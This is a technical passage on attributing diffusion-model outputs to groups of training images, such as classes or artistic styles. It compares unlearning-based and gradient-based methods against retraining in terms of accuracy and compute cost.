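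The model trained on 50,000 artworks, for example, generated a landscape whose closest training image in pixels was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. After Dai and Gifford removed all of Jones's work, the model generated almost the same landscape.

### Gradient scores

Gradient methods use the trained model. The gradient of the loss on an image with respect to the model's weights determines the direction in which training on that image would move them. If a training image and the generated image have similar gradients, training on one also reduces the loss on the other.

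TRAK, which researchers first developed for classifiers and later adapted to diffusion models, makes this comparison practical by compressing the gradients. Lu and colleagues, for instance, used random projections to reduce gradients from a model with 35.7 million weights to 4,096 numbers each. Write $\phi(x)$ for the compressed gradient of an image and $\Phi$ for the table that contains one such gradient for every training image. The score of training image $x_i$ for a generated picture $\hat x$ is

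$$\phi(x_i)^\top\left(\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I\right)^{-1}\phi(\hat x).$$

The small number $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable. The inverse matrix reduces the weight of directions that many training images share, because the model would still learn those directions if any one image were missing. This is sensible for single images, but for a group of similar images, such as the 400 in Blue Blooming, the summed scores may underestimate the effect of removing the whole group.

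D-TRAK keeps TRAK's formula but replaces the loss with the squared size of the network's output. This change does not follow from the theory behind TRAK. D-TRAK uses it because it worked better in experiments.

DAS, the method from *Diffusion Attribution Score*, uses a quantity closer to what the model generates. It estimates the KL divergence between the model's predicted distributions with and without a given training image. For a standard diffusion model, this amounts to the expected squared change in the predicted noise.

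The square matters when researchers combine scores. Let $d_i$ be the estimated change in the noise prediction from removing image $i$. If the changes simply add up, removing the whole group should give a score of

$$\Big\lVert\sum_i d_i\Big\rVert^2,\qquad\text{not}\qquad\sum_i\lVert d_i\rVert^2.$$

If 400 images all shift the prediction by the same amount in the same direction, the group's correct score is 400 times the sum of the images' separate scores. If their shifts are equally large but at right angles to one another, the correct score equals that sum. Adding the separate scores would therefore rank the two groups as equally influential. This error occurs even if each image's effect doesn't depend on the others.

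A group's score can also be either the sum or the average of its members' scores. For groups of equal size, both give the same ranking. When artists have different numbers of paintings, the sum comes closer to measuring the effect of removing all of an artist's work, while the average measures the influence of that artist's typical painting.

It is still an open question whether single-image scores can predict group effects in diffusion models. Lu and colleagues provided evidence on this by testing summed gradient scores against models retrained on half the contributors. TRAK's LDS was 8% on CIFAR-20, 3% on CelebA-HQ and −8% for the artists. D-TRAK's was 11%, −27% and 11%, respectively. Both methods did poorly, but they score influence on single pictures, while the experiment measured properties of the whole model. The GUDA experiments did measure influence on single pictures, and in those,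 averaged DAS scores came much closer to the retraining results on CIFAR-10.

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) presents TID, a method that also targets the squared change in the model's predictions but avoids the approximation introduced by random projections. The gradient of a linear layer is the product of two much shorter vectors, one for the layer's input and one for the error signal at its output. TID compares these vectors directly, so it never needs the full gradient. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the two vectors contain 3,840 numbers in total, while the full gradient contains about 2.4 million.

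Liu and colleagues then train a small network to reproduce TID's rankings from the diffusion model's internal activations. The network represents each image with as few as 768 numbers, so influential images can be found by searching for nearby vectors. The search takes milliseconds per generated image, less time than generating the image. In retraining tests, TID did better than the best unlearning-based method on two of three data sets, and the small network kept most of TID's accuracy. Both TID and the network score single images, so applying them to groups raises the same questions about adding squared effects.

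### Unlearning the generated picture

Wang and colleagues find influential training images by unlearning the generated picture once, then measuring how much the model's loss rises on each training image. Unlearning each training image separately and measuring how much the loss rises on the generated picture would have taken 118,287 runs, one for each photograph in their data set.

The reversal works because influence is approximately symmetric. Let $L(z)$ be the loss on training image $z$ and $L(\hat z)$ the loss on the generated picture, each with its prompt. Wang and colleagues change the weights by

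$$\Delta\theta=\frac{\alpha}{N}\,F^{-1}\,\nabla L(\hat z),$$

where $N$ is the number of training images and $\alpha$ sets the step size. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which estimates how much each weight matters for the training data. Dividing by it protects the important weights, so the model loses the picture without forgetting everything else. For a small step, the loss on the training image changes by

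$$\nabla L(z)^\top\Delta\theta=\frac{\alpha}{N}\,\nabla L(z)^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla L(\hat z).$$

This expression is symmetric in $z$ and $\hat z$, so unlearning the picture and checking the training image gives the same answer as unlearning the training image and checking the picture. The symmetry holds only while the steps are small enough for the linear approximation to be accurate.

Wang and colleagues change only some of the cross-attention weights, which control how the prompt affects the picture. Sometimes a single update is enough. Researchers can score a group by averaging the rise in loss over its images.

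The result still differs from a LOGO score, which measures how well a model trained without the group accounts for the picture. Wang and colleagues' method measures how well a model without the picture accounts for the group. It needs a new unlearning run for every picture, so it suits cases with few pictures and many groups. GUDA needs one run per group and can reuse the resulting models for any number of pictures.

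Serrà and colleagues also unlearn the generated picture, with a method they call MUCS. To protect the rest of the model, they continue ordinary training while raising the loss on the picture:

$$L_{\text{MUCS}}=\mathbb{E}\left[L(z)\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(L(\hat z),\,L_{\text{null}}\big)\right].$$

Here $\lambda$ is 0.2, and $L_{\text{null}}$ is the average loss of a network with random weights. The minimum removes any reward for raising the loss above $L_{\text{null}}$. Training stops when the second average reaches 95% of $L_{\text{null}}$, so the number of steps varies from picture to picture.

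This target would be far too extreme for building a reference model, since a retrained model usually still predicts the removed images quite well. But a generated picture was never in the training data, so MUCS has no retrained model to match. The change only has to be large enough to show which training images are related to the picture.

MUCS scores each training image by the relative change in its loss. If $L_1$ is the loss before unlearning and $L_2$ the loss afterward, the score at each noise level is

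$$\frac{L_2-L_1}{|L_2|+|L_1|+0.001}.$$

A rise from 0.10 to 0.12 scores 0.09, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.52 scores 0.02. Simple subtraction would score both rises 0.02. On COCO, using subtraction lowered performance by 5.7%, and removing the limit and the stopping rule lowered it by 4.2%. Sharing the noise between models mattered more than either of these choices.

### How MUCS compares in a retraining test

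Serrà and colleagues compared MUCS with other methods in their retraining test. For each of 20 generated pictures, each method selected the 2% of training images it scored highest. They then retrained a single model without any of the selected images. They ran the test six times, covering 120 generated pictures in all.

The table lists the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a picture changed more than a picture regenerated after random removal did. Each value is averaged over four measures of image similarity. Random selection would score 0.5. ArtBench-10 contains paintings in ten styles.

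| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | COCO | Minutes per CIFAR-10 picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 | 22.8 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 | 66.7 |
| D-TRAK | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 | 57.4 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 | 0.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 | 36.4 |

MUCS clearly outperformed the other methods on CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10. On COCO, its advantage over the closest competitor was statistically significant for only one of the four similarity measures, and CLIP similarity did as well as the gradient methods in a very small fraction of the time.

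Wang and colleagues' method barely beats chance, although it outperformed earlier methods in their own retraining tests. This may be partly because Serrà and colleagues wrote their own version and tuned it only on CIFAR-10, where the model has no prompts and so lacks the cross-attention to prompts that the method is meant to change.

It seems to have picked many images whose loss rises easily, whichever picture the model unlearns. On CIFAR-10, its selections for two different pictures shared 32% of their images on average, compared with 2% for random selections and 2.7% for MUCS. This overlap means the retrained model lost fewer training images in total than with the other methods, which makes a large change less likely.

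The methods also differ in which images they identify as important. On ArtBench-10, DAS and D-TRAK, which use similar calculations, shared 61% of their selected images, while DAS and CLIP similarity shared only 14%. Resembling a picture is evidently quite different from affecting the model's predictions for it.

A method can do well on this test and still rank groups poorly. In the test, each method chooses which training images to remove for each generated picture, while LOGO retraining removes predefined groups. For a generated truck, a method might select 600 trucks and 400 automobiles. If the generated truck changes after retraining without these images, they were influential together, but the test does not show whether removing all 5,000 trucks would have had more effect than removing all 5,000 automobiles.

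## How well the approximations match retraining, and what they cost

Murata and colleagues tested GUDA and several alternatives against the reference models for the CIFAR-10 classes and the 16 artistic styles, and timed every method on a single H100.

### Results for object classes

The CIFAR-10 test used 2,048 generated pictures. Times are in hours and minutes. Preparation happens once, and scoring covers all the pictures.

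| Method | Top-1 | MRR | Top-3 overlap | Spearman | Preparation | Scoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 0.727 | 0.798 | 0.475 | 0.265 | 1:07 | 0:55 | 2:02 |
| DAS | 0.716 | 0.794 | 0.473 | 0.267 | 28:47 | 6:36 | 35:24 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.662 | 0.755 | 0.462 | 0.246 | – | – | about 0:01 |
| GUDA with ESD | 0.619 | 0.732 | 0.457 | 0.241 | 0:38 | 0:55 | 1:33 |
| D-TRAK | 0.609 | 0.731 | 0.466 | 0.258 | 23:43 | 6:47 | 30:30 |
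| TRAK | 0.118 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.030 | 24:15 | 6:43 | 30:58 |
| Retraining | – | – | – | – | 206:52 | 0:55 | 207:47 |

GUDA's top class matches the reference models' for 73% of the pictures, compared with 10% for random guessing. DAS is almost as accurate but takes 17 times as long.

Because the result depends on which pictures happened to be in the test, it has a sampling error. For an agreement rate $p$ measured on $n$ pictures, the standard error is

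$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For GUDA this is about one percentage point, roughly the size of its lead over DAS, which is about 22 pictures. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 300 pictures, for example, the lead has a standard error of about 17 pictures, so it could easily be due to chance. GUDA's leads over CLIP similarity (6.5 points) and D-TRAK (11.8 points) are much too large to be due to chance.

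The formula accounts only for variation from the choice of pictures. All 2,048 rankings depend on the same ten unlearned models and the same reference models, so another set of training runs would shift the results further. Changing the number of neighbors in GUDA's target, which should hardly matter, moved the agreement by up to 0.7 points. GUDA's advantage over DAS in this test is therefore its speed.

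D-TRAK and TRAK match retraining poorly, but DAS, which also uses gradients, does nearly as well as GUDA with the right settings. Murata and colleagues' conclusion that gradient-based methods perform poorly therefore holds only for D-TRAK and TRAK. DAS's agreement with retraining fell from 0.716 to 0.293 with ten times as much regularization, the term that stabilizes its matrix inverse. Agreement also depended on how the single-image scores in a class were combined. It was 0.716 with the average of all the scores, 0.693 with the average of the ten highest, 0.655 with the median and 0.625 with the maximum.

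The table lacks an obvious baseline, an ordinary image classifier. The most influential class for a picture of a truck will often be trucks, so a classifier might match the reference models quite well. CLIP similarity works a little like a classifier, but it is crude because it represents each class by the average of only 100 small images. Without results from a good classifier, it is hard to tell how much of the 73% reflects influence and how much reflects recognizing what is in the picture.

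### Results for artistic styles

The second test used 320 pictures, 20 for each of the 16 styles.

| Method | Top-1 | MRR | Top-3 overlap | Spearman | Preparation | Scoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 0.456 | 0.582 | 0.405 | 0.239 | 7:18 | 1:36 | 8:54 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.338 | 0.467 | 0.291 | 0.117 | – | – | about 0:01 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.047 | 0.214 | 0.249 | 0.147 | 2:22 | 156:11 | 158:33 |
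| Retraining | – | – | – | – | 43:15 | 2:53 | 46:08 |

GUDA's top style matches the reference models' for 146 pictures, compared with 108 for CLIP similarity and about 20 expected from guessing. The standard error of GUDA's result is nearly three percentage points, so its lead of almost 12 points over CLIP similarity is probably real. Still, GUDA's top style differs from the reference models' for more than half of the pictures.

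Wang and colleagues' method, which unlearns the generated picture, matched retraining in only 15 cases. Murata and colleagues had it score 20 of each style's 400 training images, because even that took 29 minutes per picture. Scoring all the images would have taken an estimated 3,124 hours. The small sample may have hurt the method's accuracy, but it also did badly in the separate retraining test by Serrà and colleagues, which scored all the training images.

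The test on styles did not include DAS, the method that came closest to GUDA on CIFAR-10. The results therefore show that GUDA beats visual similarity in a text-to-image model, but not that it beats the best method based on single images.

The style evaluation also lacks a simple baseline, which is to guess the style from the prompt. Each test prompt contains phrases from one style, so this guess requires no model. It might match the reference models' results more or less often than GUDA does. Murata and colleagues could check this with their existing scores, without further training.

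### Why ReTrack does better than ESD

On CIFAR-10, GUDA's agreement with retraining fell from 0.727 to 0.619 when Murata and colleagues replaced the ReTrack forget term with the one from ESD, a concept-erasure method, and kept the same preservation term. The difference is about 220 pictures, far more than sampling error could cause.

Murata and colleagues attribute ReTrack's advantage over ESD to its target, which, unlike ESD's, comes from the loss on retained data. That is plausible, but settings can make as large a difference. With half as many epochs, ReTrack reached only 0.610, slightly below ESD. The paper reports results for 14 combinations of settings with ReTrack and one with ESD, so better settings for ESD might close part of the gap.

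Stronger evidence against erasers comes from Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*. They measured how far an unlearned model is from a retrained one by having each model generate pictures and comparing the likelihoods that both models give them:

$$\mathrm{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ret}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{ret}}(x)}{p_{\text{unl}}(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{unl}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{unl}}(x)}{p_{\text{ret}}(x)}\right].$$

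Here $p_{\text{ret}}$ is the retrained model's distribution of pictures for a prompt, and $p_{\text{unl}}$ is the unlearned model's. The measure, called FADE, is zero if the two distributions are identical. Cho and colleagues estimated the logarithms from errors in predicted noise at 100 noise levels, much as one computes a group score.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned on the UnlearnCanvas images, and painters' styles were erased one at a time. The starting model and data set are the same as in the GUDA experiments. The table gives each model's distance from a model retrained without the painters' styles.

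| Model | Monet | Picasso | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained with a different seed | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Full model, unchanged | 84.4 | 86.0 | 108.2 |
| SHS | 171.6 | 186.2 | 149.2 |
| ESD | 180.9 | 176.3 | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 214.6 | 213.3 | 216.9 |
| EraseDiff | 334.7 | 341.5 | 327.8 |

Every eraser moved the model further from retraining than it had been at the start. By the usual test, ESD and EraseDiff were nearly perfect, because a classifier almost never recognized the erased style in their pictures. (The retrained models lacked all three styles and the unlearned models only one, so the comparison is slightly uneven.)

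When Cho and colleagues asked the retrained models for a Van Gogh, the models produced a different but recognizable style that recurred across seeds, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds. ESD and EraseDiff produced pictures with hardly any style.

This supports redirecting a removed style's prompts to other styles, as GUDA does, instead of deleting the style phrases. It does not show that GUDA's replacements are the right ones, because the retrained models produced one consistent style, whereas GUDA draws anchors from many. Cho and colleagues did not test ReTrack or GUDA, so measuring FADE for GUDA's 16 unlearned style models would be useful.

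The first row of the table also suggests that models retrained with different seeds differ very little from one another compared with the effect of removing the styles. But FADE averages over many pictures, so increases and decreases in likelihood can cancel, and the score for one picture could still vary noticeably between seeds.

### Why the lower ranks are unreliable

GUDA's Spearman correlations are only 0.265 for the classes and 0.239 for the styles. Correlations this low typically mean that GUDA orders about 58% or 59% of pairs of groups correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

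On CIFAR-10, most of even this weak correlation comes from the top class. Imagine a method that names the right top class as often as GUDA but puts the other nine in random order. Its expected correlation is 0.273 when the top class is right and −0.030 when it is wrong, which averages to

$$0.727\times 0.273 - 0.273\times 0.030 \approx 0.19.$$

GUDA's actual result is not much higher. The same calculation for the styles gives 0.07, well below GUDA's actual 0.239, so its ranking of the less influential styles contains some information.

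When GUDA picks the wrong top class for a CIFAR-10 picture, it ranks the right class second in at most four cases out of ten. This follows from its mean reciprocal rank of 0.798. The 72.7% of pictures with the right top class contribute 0.727 to that average, and the other 27.3% contribute the remaining 0.071, so their own average reciprocal rank is 0.26. It would be 0.5 if the right class always came second, and about 0.21 if its position below first were random.

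The preservation term is one likely cause of the weak correlations, although no experiment has isolated its effect. For a generated truck, the horse score comes from a model that has unlearned horses. The preservation term trains that model to make the same predictions as the full model on retained images, which include trucks. This pushes the horse score toward zero, along with the scores for most other classes, so small incidental differences can decide their order. A model retrained without horses has no such constraint, so its predictions for trucks can change. Murata and colleagues do not link the bias toward zero to the weak correlations.

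Two results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. DAS has no preservation term, yet its Spearman correlation is practically the same as GUDA's. When Murata and colleagues made preservation relatively weaker by raising the weight of the forget term tenfold, the correlation rose from 0.191 to 0.265. Nearly all of that increase is what we would expect from identifying the correct top class more often.

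Noise in the reference rankings could limit every method's correlation with them. If removing horses or frogs hardly changes how a model handles trucks, seed noise may determine which of the two ranks higher, in which case no method could predict the order. All the methods except TRAK have correlations between 0.24 and 0.27, which is consistent with such a limit.

Further training runs could separate these causes. If a second set of reference models agreed closely with the first on the lower ranks, noise could not be the main problem. Researchers could then replace the preservation term with ordinary training on retained images, as in the original ReTrack, and see whether the correlation improved.

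### Why the speedup is 100 times in one case and 5 in the other

GUDA is about 100 times faster than retraining on CIFAR-10 and about five times faster for the styles. The two speedups differ mostly because of how long retraining takes. The CIFAR-10 reference models start from random weights and train for 2,400 epochs, while unlearning takes 20. The style reference models start from Stable Diffusion and train for 10,000 steps, while unlearning takes 2,000.

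Unlearning itself takes about 27 minutes per style, compared with 7 minutes per class. Compared with repeating Stable Diffusion's pretraining without each style, the speedup would look enormous, but checking the results would take too much compute.

The unlearning runs for the styles could probably be faster. Each step takes about 0.8 seconds, almost as long as a retraining step, even though the batch is only an eighth of the size. This is partly because every step also needs predictions from the frozen full model. Such small batches probably also leave much of the GPU idle.

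The hundredfold speedup applies only if the full model already exists. GUDA's preparation time of 1:07 covers only the unlearning runs, and training a full CIFAR-10 model would take roughly another 20 hours. Someone without a trained model would therefore finish about ten times sooner with GUDA than with retraining. With ten groups, the training speedup in that case can never exceed eleven times, because unlearning still needs one of the eleven training runs. The hundredfold figure is the relevant one for a company that wants to study a finished model.

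The total times for the styles also slightly favor GUDA, because scoring took 1:36 with the unlearned models and 2:53 with the retrained ones, although the calculation is the same. If both had taken 1:36, the speedup would be 5.0 instead of 5.2.

### Working out a budget

Murata and colleagues give a simple formula for the total time:

$$T_{\text{total}} = T_{\text{prep}} + Q\,t_{\text{query}},$$

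where $Q$ is the number of pictures and $t_{\text{query}}$ is the time to score one. On CIFAR-10, scoring takes 1.6 seconds per picture with either unlearned or retrained models and 11.6 seconds with DAS.

Unlearning saves time only in preparing the models, so its advantage over retraining shrinks as the number of pictures grows. For a million CIFAR-10 pictures, scoring would take about 450 hours. The total would be roughly 650 hours with retrained models and 450 with unlearned ones, a speedup of about 1.5 times.

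In the style experiment, retraining takes 2.7 hours per style, so covering all 60 styles would take about 162 hours. Unlearning all 60 would take about 27 hours. Scoring one picture takes 18 seconds with 17 models, so it should take about 65 seconds with 61.

| Pictures | Retraining, total hours | Unlearning, total hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 168 | 33 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 45 | 4.0 |
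| 10,000 | 342 | 207 | 1.7 |

Scoring could become cheaper with fewer noise levels, but the effect on accuracy would need testing.

These totals leave out storage and memory. Both approaches store a separate model for every group. The part of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that changes in fine-tuning has about 860 million weights, which take up 1.7 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so 60 copies need about 100 gigabytes. Disk space for them is inexpensive, but they exceed the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, so the program has to load them in turn.

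Tuning takes longer than the final run. At the speeds in the CIFAR-10 table, running and scoring all 14 combinations of settings would take more than a day, compared with two hours for the final version. Choosing the best settings also requires reference models. Murata and colleagues have published their code but not the trained models, so anyone repeating the comparison has to retrain them first.

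Times from different papers can also be hard to compare. Serrà and colleagues report 67 minutes per CIFAR-10 image for DAS, while the total in the GUDA experiment works out to about one minute per image. Serrà and colleagues tested far fewer images, so their preparation time per image was probably higher. They also used 100 noise samples per image, whereas Murata and colleagues computed gradients at only ten noise levels.

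GUDA may not stay faster than methods that score single images. Liu and colleagues report that the small network they trained to imitate gradient scores reduces the computation per image by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. It would score groups much faster than GUDA, but nobody has checked against leave-one-group-out retraining whether averages of its scores rank groups as well as averages of DAS scores do.

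### Choosing a method

Retraining makes most sense when there are few groups and each run is short. The 16 style runs took 43 hours on one GPU, and because they are independent, 16 GPUs could finish them in under three hours. An approximation would save most of that time, but the saving is hardly worthwhile if its top style differs from retraining's for more than half of the pictures. Retraining is also safer when the result depends on the lower ranks or the size of the scores, as when dividing payments. Such uses also need several seeds per group.

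Unlearning is better suited to cases where retraining the model would take days or weeks, the data is divided into groups in one fixed way, and the only question is which group had the most influence. A developer looking for the likely source of a fault can tolerate some wrong answers, because they will examine the data next anyway.

DAS is worth considering if the data may be regrouped later. Once it has scored every training image for a picture, researchers can average the scores by class, artist or year without further training, while GUDA needs new unlearning runs for each grouping. At the CIFAR-10 speeds, DAS would take less total time than GUDA after about 17 groupings into ten groups, assuming the same 2,048 pictures. The accuracy of DAS for groups in text-to-image models still needs testing.

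Visual similarity is enough for a first look, or for finding training images that resemble a picture. It takes about a minute and agreed with retraining on 66% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. How well it works depends heavily on the data. Serrà and colleagues combined three measures that take little compute, two that compare images and one that compares the prompts or labels. In their retraining test on COCO, the combination scored 0.755 and their own unlearning method scored 0.757. On CIFAR-10, the combination scored 0.605 and the unlearning method scored 0.897.

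For a few important pictures, one option is to find the three most likely styles with GUDA and then retrain once without each. This takes about eight hours of retraining instead of 162, but it can miss the right style. The MRR for the 16 styles implies that the reference models' top style is outside GUDA's top three for at least a fifth of the pictures. A longer shortlist would be less likely to miss it, and with 60 styles the list might need to be longer still.

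### Checking the method on a few groups first

Before relying on unlearning for a large number of groups, researchers can retrain without a few of them and compare. For the 60 styles, a reasonable plan would be:

1. Retrain without each of four styles, including two that look alike. If the groups differ in size, include a large one and a small one.
2. Repeat one of these runs with a new seed, to see how much the scores change by chance.
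3. Train one more model without the same number of randomly chosen images. Zhang and colleagues use this kind of control on a collection of paintings, to check that removing a coherent set of images has effects beyond those of removing any equal number.
4. Unlearn the same four styles, using two of them to choose the settings and keeping the other two for the test.
5. Score several hundred pictures of the kind to be studied. For the two test styles, count how often the unlearned and retrained models agree on which is more influential, and compare the size of the scores. With 400 pictures, the sampling error of the agreement is at most 2.5 percentage points, and chance agreement is 50%.

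The six training runs take about 16 hours and unlearning takes 27, so preparation takes about 43 hours, roughly a quarter of the time full retraining would take. Two styles are too few to estimate how often GUDA would find the most influential of all 60, but testing them can reveal serious errors before anyone relies on the results for the others. If the unlearned models' scores differ from the retrained ones by much more than a change of seed would explain, it would be better to combine the styles into fewer, larger groups and retrain.
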